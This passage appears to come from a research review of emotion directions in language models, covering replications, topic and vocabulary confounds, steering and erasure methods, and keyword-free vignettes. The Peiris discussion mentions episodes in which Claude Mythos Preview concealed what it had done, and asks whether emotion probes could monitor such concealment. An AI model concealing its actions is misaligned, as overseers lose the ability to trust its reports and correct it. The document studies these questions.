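Emotion directions also capture valence when they are extracted from human writing instead of synthetic stories. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, extracted eight emotion directions from 7,417 examples in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labeled by emotion. A classifier given only a tweet's scores on those directions told positive from negative tweets with 89% accuracy in one Qwen model and 91% in another. They did not test arousal.

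### Claude's stories in a base model

Hollowell kept the same story writer but used a different model to read the stories. He ran his full-size remake of Claude's stories through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. He alone checked the sample of 300 stories, and two failed. One never conveyed the intended exasperation, and the other showed guilt instead of perplexity.

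The results were close to Claude's. On the 45 emotions with human ratings, the correlation was 0.72 for valence (95% interval 0.54 to 0.85) and 0.67 for arousal (0.48 to 0.80). Claude's stories gave nearly the same arousal correlation in two very different readers, which is consistent with the stories determining it. But Hollowell's set has 133 times as many stories per emotion as the sets from Apertus and Gemma, so the stronger arousal result could be due to either the set's size or its writer.

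Hollowell nevertheless does not count arousal as replicated, because he required each axis to be stable across layers and across emotion lists of different sizes. When he recomputed the components from random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three subsets, and its median correlation fell to 0.43. Its correlation also changed sign between layers, from 0.47 at layer 17 to −0.41 at layer 26, and was stable only from layer 27 of 46 onward. List size probably explains an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions and found no single component that captured arousal well.

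Hollowell then asked how much of the structure exists before the model does any processing. A transformer starts by looking up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token. He averaged the token embeddings for each story and applied the same subtraction and neutral projection to the averages. The valence correlation was already 0.48, while the arousal correlation was 0.18. Word choice alone therefore accounts for a good part of the valence result, even in stories that avoid naming the emotion.

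He concludes that the network itself has to build the representation of arousal. This is less certain than it sounds, because without the neutral projection the two embedding correlations are much closer, at 0.38 and 0.28. The test also covers only the second component, and arousal in the embeddings may lie partly on another one.

Hollowell ran the directions over 47,274 natural documents to see what they respond to outside the stories. For 52.6% of the directions, the strongest activation was on a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the". This tendency is not specific to the emotion directions. In a direct comparison, 200 random directions peaked on such tokens 66.0% of the time, and the emotion directions 51.5% of the time.

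Many of the odd peaks also made sense in context. For 36 emotions, the peak token was the digit in an anonymized name such as "NAME_1", often in a passage about how that person felt. The surrounding passages mostly fit the emotion even where the peak token did not. A list of peak tokens is therefore poor evidence about what a direction represents, whether or not the tokens seem to fit.

Another of his checks does little to rule out confounds, because confounded directions would pass it too. Pairs of directions that pointed the same way also tended to be active on the same tokens of natural text, with a correlation of 0.907 across all pairs. But a score is a dot product with the direction, so two similar directions will give similar scores on almost any text. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two directions' scores would equal their cosine.

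### When arousal lies on the third component

A psychological dimension need not fall on a single principal component. In Hollowell's data, the second component explains 13.4% of the variation and the third 11.6%. When two components explain such similar amounts, a small change in the stories or the list of emotions can rotate them within the plane they span.

Suppose some axis in the plane of the second and third components correlates with human arousal ratings at 0.75, and the second component lies at an angle *θ* to that axis. If the emotions are spread about equally along both components, the second component's correlation with arousal is roughly 0.75 × cos *θ*, which gives 0.53 at 45 degrees and 0.17 at 77 degrees. The plane still captures arousal equally well, but at 77 degrees most of it lies along the third component, which the standard test doesn't include.

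In Gemma 2, arousal was spread across the second and third components. At layer 26, the second component alone correlated with arousal at 0.41, while the best combination of the two reached 0.71. At layer 31, the figures were 0.67 and 0.75. Sofroniew and colleagues had noticed a similar mixture in Claude.

The low arousal correlations on Apertus's stories are therefore ambiguous. The stories may differ little in arousal, or they may differ in arousal as much as Gemma's do but also differ strongly in something else, such as length or the amount of dialogue, which the second component captures instead. The stories would be responsible in both cases, but in the second, the directions would still reflect differences in arousal, along with a large confound.

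Predicting the ratings from several components together would help settle this. The prediction needs testing on emotions left out of the fit, because extra components improve the fit even when they are noise. For example, five noise components would reach a correlation of about 0.34 with the ratings of 45 emotions. Hollowell reached 0.89 when he fitted arousal to several components, close to the 0.87 from a similar fit by Sun and colleagues.

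### Differences in procedure

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) applied the same procedure and the same short passages about 21 emotions to twelve small models. In the assistant versions of five model families, the tables of similarities between emotions correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. Jeong suggests that the shared structure could come from the training objective, overlapping training data or language itself. The shared passages are another possible source, because any confound in them would appear in every model and raise the agreement.

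When the procedure varied, the agreement collapsed. Jeong had already found in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) that the method for large models does not carry over directly to small ones. In the later paper, Jeong had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B generate their own emotional texts under two procedures. The procedures differed in eight ways:

- the number of prompts
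- the number of samples per prompt
- whether the model chose its words at random or always took the likeliest
- the maximum length
- the token position of the activation
- the layer
- the use of a chat format
- the baseline for the subtraction

The similarity tables from the two procedures correlated at only 0.02 in Mistral and 0.03 in Llama.

All eight settings changed together, so this result doesn't show that each one matters much. It is still a good reason for caution, and Hollowell cites it as a reason to copy every published setting. For each emotion, one procedure used ten samples from each of five prompts, and the other used a single sample from a single prompt. A direction from one text per emotion mostly represents that text's plot, so it would agree poorly with any other direction. The larger set's 50 samples per emotion may contain only about five different texts, because that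 procedure always took the most likely next word, which normally produces the same text every time from the same prompt. Jeong also describes the numerical precision of one condition inconsistently, so precision may have changed too.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of Anthropic's study with Llama 3.1 8B and 205,200 new stories, and reports that nine of eleven checks passed. The exception was steering. In Claude, adding the directions associated with preferred activities raised the model's ratings of activities, while in Llama it lowered them slightly (correlation −0.96, against 0.85 in Claude). Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's strong suppression of unsafe activities under positive steering. Hong did not test valence and arousal as components, so the report doesn't help with the question of arousal.

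### Is arousal a confound or part of fear?

These studies assume the directions should contain arousal, because human emotions differ in how much arousal they involve. But a fear direction that contains a lot of arousal will also respond to other agitated states. Whether that is an error depends on what the researcher wants to claim about fear.

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose the model represents each emotion by its valence, its arousal and a part specific to fear. Terror is (−1, 1, 1), quiet dread is (−1, −1, 1) and anger is (−1, 1, 0). A researcher could subtract the average of anger, excitement, sadness and contentment from the terror stories. The valence and arousal of those four cancel out, so all of terror's arousal stays in the direction. Or the researcher could subtract only anger and excitement, which are as arousing as terror, so that arousal drops out. With each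 direction scaled to length 1, the scores are:

| Text | Arousal left in | Arousal matched |
|---|---|---|
| Terror | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Quiet dread | 0.58 | 1.41 |
| Anger | 1.15 | 0.71 |

The direction that still includes arousal gives anger twice the score of quiet dread, so it is a bad detector of fear. The arousal-matched direction scores dread above anger but doesn't separate dread from terror.

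There is a good case for treating arousal as part of fear. Typical fear is agitated, and people who call someone "terrified" mean partly that the person is not calm. If a study asks how a model represents the ordinary concept of fear, or whether it arranges emotions as people do, removing arousal removes part of what is being studied. Matching fear and sadness stories on arousal can also distort the stimulus set, because the writer has to produce unusually calm fear or unusually agitated sadness. The resulting direction may describe those unusual cases better than ordinary fear. This view depends on a contested theory, since psychologists disagree about whether valence and arousal adequately describe emotional experience.

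Even if arousal is part of fear, a writer's way of conveying it is not. One writer may give every frightened character a pounding heart and write in short sentences, while another relies on the situation. The crossed design suggests such habits could matter, because the arousal correlation changed with the writer while the list of emotions stayed the same. A researcher who wants to keep arousal in the direction still needs to know how much of it the stories contain, and whether it comes from the emotion or the writer's style.

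Arousal is a confound for claims about fear specifically. If steering with a fear direction makes a model behave recklessly, the researcher can't attribute the recklessness to fear without checking that an equally arousing direction, such as one for excitement, doesn't have the same effect. A monitor meant to detect fear but not enthusiasm needs a similar check.

Arousal is also a confound when the claim is about valence. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) critiques the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks. One example concerns the tasks that models prefer. On these tasks, the emotion probes' activations correlated with the emotions' arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, depending on the model, and with their valence at −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the probes were tracking heightened engagement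 rather than positive feeling.

Someone who had looked only at an "enthusiastic" probe could easily have concluded that the models enjoyed these tasks. The authors could avoid that mistake because they had probes for many emotions, including unpleasant ones that are just as arousing. The result may not hold for every model or set of tasks. In Hong's Llama experiment, the three emotions most closely associated with preferred activities were "satisfied", "content" and "soothed", all pleasant and fairly calm. But Hong's list included unsafe and repellent activities, which would make valence matter more.

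Peiris suspects that the probes may track situations, such as having few options left or being watched, which people happen to describe in emotional language. Matching on arousal would not remove this confound. Peiris proposes testing this on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic analyzed those episodes with features from a sparse autoencoder, a method that finds directions without using emotion labels, but the card reports no emotion probe results for them. If the emotion probes stayed flat while the concealment features were active, they would be a poor way to monitor for concealment. But this would not show that the probes track situations when they do respond, since a model could represent emotions accurately and still conceal something calmly.

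## A topic imbalance planted on purpose

None of these replications could measure how much a single confound changes a direction, because nobody knew which confounds the stories contained. Xenos and colleagues planted a known one, a topic imbalance. They took ten concepts from AXBENCH, sorted the instructions into five topic clusters, and built two training sets of equal size. One set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the examples in the other came from a single cluster.

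They subtracted the grand mean to get a direction for each concept, then steered with it. The score runs from 0 to 2 and is the harmonic mean of three ratings: how fully the response includes the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The ordinary direction scored 0.565 on the natural mix. The results on the skewed set were:

| Direction | Steering score | Cosine with the topic |
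|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (grand mean subtracted) | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Ordinary, with the known topic direction deleted | 0.583 | 0 |
| Contrastive covariance steering, their own method | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skew cut the ordinary direction's score by 46%. A vector whose cosine with the topic is 0.849 can have a cosine of at most 0.53 with anything perpendicular to the topic, so steering with it mostly added the topic. Steering harder would add more of the concept but also more of the topic, making the responses less relevant.

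Xenos and colleagues call the second method an oracle because it requires knowing the topic of every text. The oracle scored slightly higher than the ordinary direction did on the natural mix. This could be chance, since each score averages only ten concepts. But the natural mix also had confounds, because AXBENCH's genres are imbalanced.

A 90% skew is large, but topic can dominate a direction even when nobody plants an imbalance. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity from search queries from a Czech cancer center's website. The share of high-grade queries with a low-grade partner on the same topic was 79% for medical urgency, 54% for psychological urgency and zero for sensitivity. Topic explained 12% and 22% of the variance in scores along the two urgency directions, and 81% along the sensitivity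 direction. Some of that 81% is legitimate, since sensitivity depends on the subject by definition. But the direction mostly separated clinical queries from administrative ones and was poor at telling highly sensitive medical topics from ordinary ones.

### Contrastive covariance steering

The method of Xenos and colleagues needs no topic labels. It uses the fact that a topic usually varies among the texts for other concepts too.

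Let *g* be the grand mean and *d* the target class's average activation minus *g*, which is the ordinary direction. The first step is to compute a scatter matrix for each class, where *h* is the pooled activation of one text:

*S* = average of (*h* − *g*)(*h* − *g*)ᵀ over the texts in the class

A class's scatter along an axis is the average squared distance of its texts from the grand mean along that axis. It is large if the texts vary a lot along the axis or if their mean is far from the grand mean.

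The second step subtracts the average scatter of the other classes, *N*, from the scatter of the target class, *S*ₜ. The weight *r* sets how strongly the other classes count:

*A* = *S*ₜ − *rN*

The third step finds the *k* leading eigenvectors of *A*, called *w*₁ to *wₖ*. These are the perpendicular axes along which the target's scatter most exceeds the weighted scatter of the others. The last step keeps only the part of *d* that lies along them:

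*v* = (*w*₁·*d*)*w*₁ + … + (*wₖ*·*d*)*wₖ*

In a story corpus, this filter could catch some fiction-specific confounds that Anthropic's neutral projection misses, because the stories about other emotions also vary in narrator, dialogue and bodily detail.

Take the earlier example with ten classes and perpendicular concept and topic effects of size 1 and 2, where the topic appears in 90% of the target texts and 20% of the others. The ordinary direction was (0.9, 1.26), which has a cosine of 0.81 with the topic. The scatter matrices have these entries, leaving out noise that is equal in all directions and so doesn't affect the axes:

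| | Along the concept | Along the topic | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | 0.81 | 1.95 | 1.13 |
| Average of the other classes | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.014 |
| Target minus 20 times the average | 0.61 | −11.2 | 0.85 |

With *r* = 20, the topic axis becomes strongly negative while the concept axis stays positive. The leading eigenvector is about (0.997, 0.07), so the filtered direction is almost purely the concept.

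The weight *r* strongly affects the result. With *r* = 1, the cosine with the topic falls only from 0.81 to 0.78. Xenos and colleagues offer *r* = 1 and *k* = 32 as defaults, but in their main experiments they tuned both for each concept, using weights as high as 300. On AXBENCH, tuning raised the score by 0.14 to 0.19 over the default. They do not state which values they used in the planted test.

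### Confounds found only in the target class

The example works because the topic also appears in the other classes. Suppose instead that a property of the same size appears in 90% of the target texts and in no others, like a stock gesture that a writer uses for only one emotion. With *k* = 1, the cosine between the filtered direction and the confound is:

| Weight *r* | Topic also in 20% of other texts | Property in no other texts |
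|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

The filter makes the second confound slightly worse. Neither the concept nor the property occurs in the other classes, so the scatter of those classes can't be used to tell the two apart. A larger weight doesn't help, because the entry for the concept turns negative at *r* = 81 and the entry for the property only at *r* = 92, so the concept would be lost first.

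Xenos and colleagues do not state in the main text or the appendices which classes they skewed. They can't have skewed all of them equally, because subtracting the grand mean would then have canceled the topic, and the ordinary direction could not have reached a cosine of 0.849. The most likely design skews only the target class and leaves the others with their natural mix, in which one of five clusters would hold very roughly 20% of the texts. The method handles that case well, so its low cosine of 0.071 is good evidence about topics that several classes share, but not about the slack jaws in Claude's "surprised" stories.

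*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a harder kind of confound. The models it examines judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, the models almost always output "contradiction" when they succeeded and "entailment" when they failed. A vector computed from successes and failures therefore captures a preference for one label, whether or not it also captures any reasoning. One proposed remedy is to balance successes and failures within each class, which changes the stimulus set rather than filtering the vector.

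The filter can also remove too much. If the other classes share part of the target concept, a large weight suppresses that part as well. Xenos and colleagues tested seven emotions in three models. The tuned weight was 10 or 30 for happiness in every model, but 1 or less in 12 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model. A plausible reason is that anger, contempt and disgust are all unpleasant, while happiness has little in common with most of the other six. The problem could be much worse with Anthropic's 171 emotions, many of which are near-synonyms.

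Contrastive covariance steering beat the next best steering method on the emotion benchmark by 13% to 27%, but some of that gain evidently came from something other than removing shared confounds. In five of the 21 combinations, the tuned weight on the other classes' scatter was zero, so the method just kept the target's strongest axes.

### Deleting a labeled topic

If every text has a topic label, a researcher can estimate the topic direction and delete it, as the oracle does. The corrected direction is *d* − (*u*·*d*)*u*, where *u* is the topic direction scaled to length 1. This works perfectly if topic and concept are perpendicular. If their cosine is 0.5, the deletion also removes the part of the concept that lies along the topic, and the result has a cosine of 0.87 with the concept.

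The estimate of *u* can also be confounded. If a set has equal numbers of target and comparison texts, and 90% of the target texts but 20% of the comparison texts are on the topic, then 82% of the on-topic texts show the concept, compared with 11% of the off-topic texts. Subtracting the average of all off-topic texts from the average of all on-topic texts therefore gives a topic direction that contains a good deal of the concept. Comparing on-topic with off-topic texts separately within the target and comparison groups avoids this.

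Linear concept erasure edits the activations instead of the direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Its method equalizes those averages while changing the activations as little as possible. For a label with two values, let *e* be the difference between the two averages, *m* the overall average and *Σ* the covariance matrix of the activations. Each activation *x* then becomes:

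*x*′ = *x* − *e* × [*e*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *m*)] / [*e*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*e*]

The covariance matrix makes this projection oblique rather than orthogonal. The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers and only on the data used to fit the eraser.

Erasing a confound causes problems when it is correlated with the concept, which is also when erasure is needed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this correlation, no representation can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both over the whole dataset and within each class while keeping a linear signal for the target. If target texts still differ from comparison texts, and a larger share of them are on the topic, then on-topic texts will differ on average from off-topic texts even if topic has no effect within either class. Making those averages equal requires introducing an artificial difference to cancel the real one.

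He and colleagues therefore propose a task-conditional version that removes only the differences between on-topic and off-topic texts within each class. Take the two-group example again, with equal groups, effects of size 1 and 2, and noise of variance 0.5. The methods give these directions:

| Method | Concept part | Topic part | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
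| LEACE | 0.46 | −0.13 | 0.96 |
| Task-conditional LEACE | 1 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Topic estimated within groups, then deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 |

LEACE makes the direction much cleaner but removes more than half of the concept part, so sampling noise matters about twice as much. The task-conditional version keeps the whole concept part but leaves a third of the topic part, because it permits any topic signal that follows from the concept. That is reasonable for He and colleagues, who want to share medical images without revealing more than the diagnosis does. The simple deletion is better for extracting a concept direction in this example, provided the topic estimate comes from within the groups.

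Their tests used image embeddings, not language models, but one result is relevant to checking a stimulus set. In a set of chest X-rays, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. After LEACE, an attacker using only the embeddings could guess whether a tube was present less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. Similarly, a topic probe can perform at chance on a whole stimulus set while topic remains detectable within the target texts or within the comparison texts, so researchers should also run the probe within each group.

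These corrections, like the tuned probe, fail when every target text is on the topic and no comparison text is. The topic and concept labels are then identical, so LEACE erases the concept along with the topic.

### How much contamination a direction tolerates

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted some of their contrastive pairs in one of three ways: replacing them with random strings of characters, swapping their labels, or substituting pairs written for a different behavior. They tested three models on six behaviors, such as power seeking and survival instinct, with 1,000 pairs per behavior, 800 of them for extraction. Steering mostly still worked at 10% to 20% contamination but could deteriorate sharply beyond that.

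Averaging explains much of this. Suppose *d* is the clean direction and a share *q* of the pairs is bad. If the bad pairs are random text, the average is about (1 − *q*)*d*, and if their labels are swapped, it is (1 − 2*q*)*d*. Both shorten the vector without changing its direction, as Anderson and colleagues found, and a researcher can compensate by increasing the steering strength. If the bad pairs are for another behavior with direction *b*, the average is (1 − *q*)*d* + *qb*, which points in a different direction. When *b* is perpendicular to *d* and equally long, the cosine with the clean direction is 0.97 at 20% contamination but falls to 0.83 at 40%.

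A tolerance of 20% doesn't rule out problems from stimulus set confounds, because the imbalance in the planted-topic test was probably closer to 70 percentage points, and topic may well affect activations more than the concept does. The experiment also showed that a direction can steer its intended behavior almost as well as before while promoting the injected behavior, so a good steering score doesn't show that the direction is free of confounds.

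With about ten times as many pairs, the results varied less, but the effects of contamination remained. An estimator by Lee and Valiant, which gives less weight to points far from the average, repaired most of the damage from random text, swapped labels and opposing behaviors. It was less reliable when the injected behavior resembled the intended one. In one case it moved the vector closer to the injected behavior because it gave less weight to the valid examples. It would probably do similar harm to a set in which 90% of the target texts share a topic, because it would give less weight to the few texts on other topics, which could help separate the concept from the topic.

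### What planting can show that replication cannot

Two replications may agree because they share a confound, and when they disagree, as with Apertus's and Gemma's stories, they usually differ in many ways. In a planted test, the researcher changes one property by a known amount, so the drop from 0.565 to 0.306 can be attributed to topic, unless it arose by chance. The researcher also knows which direction to look for in the result and can measure how much of that direction a remedy removes.

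A planted imbalance can test the checks as well as the remedies. Someone could extract a "desperate" direction from stories that all involve money trouble, then run the checks that Anthropic used on its story directions. If this confounded direction also activates on relevant passages of natural text and on the message about an eviction notice, passing those checks is weak evidence that the original direction is free of a topic confound.

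Testing only a 90% skew doesn't show the effect of smaller imbalances, which are more likely to go unnoticed. *CENDRe* (2026), which tests concept extraction on synthetic shapes, plants an irrelevant shape in 40%, 50% or 60% of one class and in 60%, 50% or 40% of the other, respectively. A similar series for text could show how much imbalance it takes to distort a direction. It should include a property that only the target class has, since contrastive covariance steering is likely to fail in that case.

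A test with a planted confound can't measure how much of that confound an existing corpus contains, and it covers only the confounds that someone thought to plant. A replication with a new writer can expose writing habits that nobody suspected.

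## Vocabulary that remains when emotion words are banned

Researchers who know the topic of every text can estimate a topic direction and remove it. Words associated with an emotion are harder to control for, because nobody has labels for them and writers can hardly avoid them. Stories about grief often mention a hospital, a funeral or a coat still hanging by the door, even if the word "grief" never appears. A direction extracted from these stories could represent their shared vocabulary rather than the feeling.

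Anthropic's ban on emotion words doesn't prevent an emotion direction from picking up vocabulary about settings. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem with sparse autoencoder features. The researchers picked the features that responded most strongly to each emotion, then checked which words those features made the model more likely to produce. The top feature for excitement promoted "festival", "concert" and "camping", and the top feature for confusion promoted "street", "city" and "sidewalk".

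### Keeman's keyword-free vignettes

Many studies of emotion in language models use texts that name the emotion, such as "I was devastated". In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, tested whether the usual results hold without those words. Keeman wrote 96 vignettes, 12 for each of eight emotions, that convey the emotion only through situations and behavior. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with cold coffee, an untouched plate, and a man's photo next to a small urn.

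He wrote about each emotion in three topic domains. Grief, for example, appears as bereavement, a destroyed career and the end of a relationship, with four vignettes for each. He also wrote 96 neutral texts on the same topics and added 80 texts from the public collection crowd-enVENT that do name the emotion. He ran all the texts through base and chat versions of three models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

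Probes distinguished the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.999 in every model, and reached that level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Identifying which of the eight emotions a text expressed was harder. The AUC was 0.999 or higher on the texts that name the emotion, but between 0.933 and 0.989 on the vignettes, with the largest drops in the smallest models. Keeman concludes that models can detect that a text is emotional without keywords, and that keywords help them identify which emotion the text expresses.

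These scores rule out the simplest explanation, that the probes respond only to emotion words. They are weaker evidence against the probes relying on other vocabulary, because the neutral texts were flat and procedural, and a probe could have succeeded by separating vivid prose from dull prose. To check this, Keeman wrote 24 more neutral texts, on subjects like watchmaking and tidal flats, to match the vignettes in sensory detail and approximate length. In the smallest chat model, the trained probe gave these texts an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes.

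That is good evidence against vividness as the explanation. But Keeman deliberately kept relationships, danger and stakes out of these texts, so they also lack the words people use to write about those subjects. A probe that responded to words about family trouble would also give the watchmaking text a low score.

The probes may also have scored higher because topics in the test data also appeared in training. The cross-validation that Keeman describes balances the emotions across the folds but doesn't hold out topics, so a probe tested on one bereavement vignette had probably been trained on others.

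Keeman used a permutation test to separate emotion from topic. For each emotion, he compared how similar its vignettes were across topics with how similar they were to vignettes for other emotions. He then shuffled the labels to estimate how often a gap that large would arise by chance. None of the 48 tests, one for each emotion in each model, was significant after correction for multiple testing.

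Grief came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.006 in one model and 0.004 in another. Among 48 independent tests, two or more would fall below 0.01 by chance about 8% of the time. Keeman estimates that his tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting gaps of the size he saw for most emotions, so the null result isn't strong evidence against emotion clusters either.

Keeman also copied activations from texts that name an emotion into a model processing a vignette. Copying between different emotions, such as from a rage text into a grief vignette, succeeded in every case, while copying within the same emotion succeeded in 75% to 87.5% of cases. Keeman infers that the copied activations carry a general signal that something emotional is happening, and that the model then identifies the specific emotion from the vignette. However, he defines success as a shift toward the source text's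 emotion, so a perfect score for copying rage into grief would mean that rage itself carried over. The experiment supports his conclusion only if success actually meant that the model gave the vignette's own emotion.

### AIPsy-Affect and its matched versions

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) then introduced a larger set of 480 texts. It has 192 keyword-free vignettes, four for each combination of eight emotions and six domains, such as financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance. Each has a neutral version with the same characters, setting and objects. The remaining texts are 48 milder vignettes and 48 vivid neutral narratives.

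In one of the rage vignettes, a father has thrown papers across the floor. His daughter's college fund is empty, and his brother's signature is on the withdrawal form. The brother took the money in six transactions over nine months, each just under the reporting threshold. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again.

In the neutral version, the father has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown by 4%, his brother co-signed the original account, and the six transactions are automatic deposits. The father checks the account on his phone and goes back to his spreadsheet. The two versions have 82 and 81 words.

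Both versions have the same family, paperwork, savings account and length, so subtracting one from the other removes these features. The result reflects the difference between a theft and a routine review, but also the different words used to describe them. "Zero", "withdrawal" and "threshold" appear only in the rage version, and "grown", "deposits" and "spreadsheet" only in the neutral one.

Keeman wrote all the texts and judged their intensity himself, without a panel of readers to rate them. He checked them with three software tools instead. He reports rank statistics for how well each tool separates the 192 vignettes from their neutral versions, and these convert directly into AUCs:

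| Tool | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | Combines the valence of the words on a list | 0.69 |
| NRC Emotion Lexicon | Share of words associated with negative emotion | 0.61 |
| DistilRoBERTa classifier | Small transformer trained to label emotions in context | 0.73 |

Keeman argues that the affect is in the situations, not the vocabulary. The keyword-free texts contain 441 words that VADER rates as strongly valenced, and none of them is the name of an emotion. Frequent ones include "hand", "block", "wrong" and "died". This is convincing evidence that he kept to the ban. But ordinary words still carry much of the signal, since VADER came close to the contextual classifier while mostly ignoring context.

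The tools did much worse at telling the emotions apart. VADER gave the amazement vignettes a more negative median score than the rage vignettes. The classifier picked the right emotion for 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% for a control set that names the emotions. Its accuracy was low partly because it often detected no emotion. On average, it gave the vignettes a probability of only 0.44 of being emotional.

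None of these tools were trained on the vignettes, but a probe is. It can therefore learn that "withdrawal" tends to go with rage in this set, an association no emotion lexicon would list. A fair test of the vocabulary needs a word-based method trained on the same texts as the probe.

Keeman recognizes this problem for loathing. One pattern he mentions is calling a child a "scheduling problem", which contains no word for disgust but may often occur near disgust in a model's training data. He recommends analyzing the loathing results separately. The other seven emotions could have the same problem, since the characters in their texts also lose money and sit in hospitals.

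The larger set may still be too small for the permutation test. Keeman had estimated that the test would need about 36 vignettes per emotion, and *AIPsy-Affect* has 24.

### Matched pairs for other concepts

Interpretability researchers also use matched pairs for concepts other than emotion. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared matched pairs with unmatched texts. They wanted directions that make a model decline to answer a question because it is ambiguous, concerns something the model can't know, or asks for something harmful. They made the pairs by having another language model change one part of each question. Removing "2006" from "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?", for example, makes the question ambiguous, because more than one film has that title.

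In the unmatched sets, the two groups of questions came from separate existing datasets. At the same steering strength, the directions from matched pairs had a larger effect on how often Qwen3-4B declined, for all three reasons. Itai and colleagues needed only 64 pairs per direction. Their comparison favors the matched pairs somewhat, because the test questions for both kinds of direction came from the matched set.

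A shared template also controls only the words outside the part that changes. In one pair, the harmful request is for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, and the harmless request is for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. If many pairs are like this one, the direction can represent the difference between crime and housekeeping as well as harm.

Other stimulus sets use pairs of texts that differ less. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which differ in one word. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) adds 23 concepts with 50 pairs each and controls for word frequency and part of speech. Even single-word changes can leave a confound if the replacement words have something in common besides the concept.

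For truth, vocabulary differences can be removed by using exactly the same words in the true and false sentences. For example, the true sentences could be "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of Italy", and the false ones could swap the two cities. Any method that uses only which words occur, and not their order, will give both groups the same average. Emotional stories rarely allow this, since a writer needs different events, and so different words, to make a character furious.

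When researchers can't balance the words, they can measure how much the words matter. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used 40 sets of sentence pairs, training probes on one set and testing them on others. Accuracy was related to how many words the two sets shared, but the researchers concluded that this overlap didn't explain away the probes' success. The same analysis would work for the six domains in *AIPsy-Affect*.

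When the label belongs to a single word, one can also check directly for memorization. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) assigned every distinct word a random part of speech and retrained the probe. A probe that relied only on recognizing words would learn the random labels as easily as the real ones. Labels that apply to whole stories require a different baseline.

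### Emotions from averaged word vectors

*World Properties without World Models*, by Elan Barenholtz, uses static word embeddings as that baseline. These are older and much simpler than today's language models. Each word has one vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its word vectors, then applied Anthropic's recipe for emotion directions to those averages. If *d* is an emotion's direction and *w*₁ to *wₙ* are the vectors of the words in a story, the story's score is:

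*d*·(*w*₁ + … + *wₙ*)/*n* = (*d*·*w*₁ + … + *d*·*wₙ*)/*n*

The method gives every word a fixed score for each emotion, and a story's score is the average of its words' scores. Word order makes no difference, and no word affects another's score.

In place of Anthropic's unreleased stories, Barenholtz used a public replication in which Qwen2.5-7B wrote one story for each pairing of 12 emotions and 100 topics. The model often used banned emotion words, and the set's creator discarded those stories, which is the main reason only 709 of the 1,200 remained. Each emotion has between 41 and 91 stories left, so the emotions no longer share the same topics. Barenholtz reduced the effect of this mismatch by testing on 25 topics that were not in the training stories.

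He used three sets of word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) and compared directions from the stories with directions from the emotion's name alone. To get the latter, he took the static vector for the name and subtracted the average vector for the other eleven names. The ranges cover the three sets of vectors:

| Source of the direction | AUC on new topics | Right emotion out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
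| Stories | 0.84–0.88 | 41–51% |
| The emotion's name alone | 0.75–0.80 | 28–33% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 8% |

The emotion's name alone accounts for 75% to 80% of the story directions' margin over chance when measured by AUC, and somewhat over half when measured by accuracy. The name is informative even though it doesn't appear in any of the stories, because its vector resembles the vectors of the words that usually surround it. For example, a ban on "grief" still allows "funeral", which is close to "grief" in the embedding.

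A writer who is forbidden to use an emotion word might use related words more, so Barenholtz also tested Reddit comments from GoEmotions, which people had written without a ban. The average AUC over 27 emotions was 0.79 to 0.82. He then removed every comment that contained any of 244 emotion names and related words, about a quarter of the total. The average AUC fell by about 0.01, to between 0.78 and 0.81.

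### The untested vignettes

Keeman's vignettes show that a probe can succeed without emotion keywords, but the probe may still rely on the remaining words. In other keyword-free texts, Barenholtz's baseline of averaged static vectors identifies emotions fairly well from such words alone. Nobody seems to have published a test of this baseline on the vignettes, so it isn't known how much of the probes' success there depends on vocabulary.

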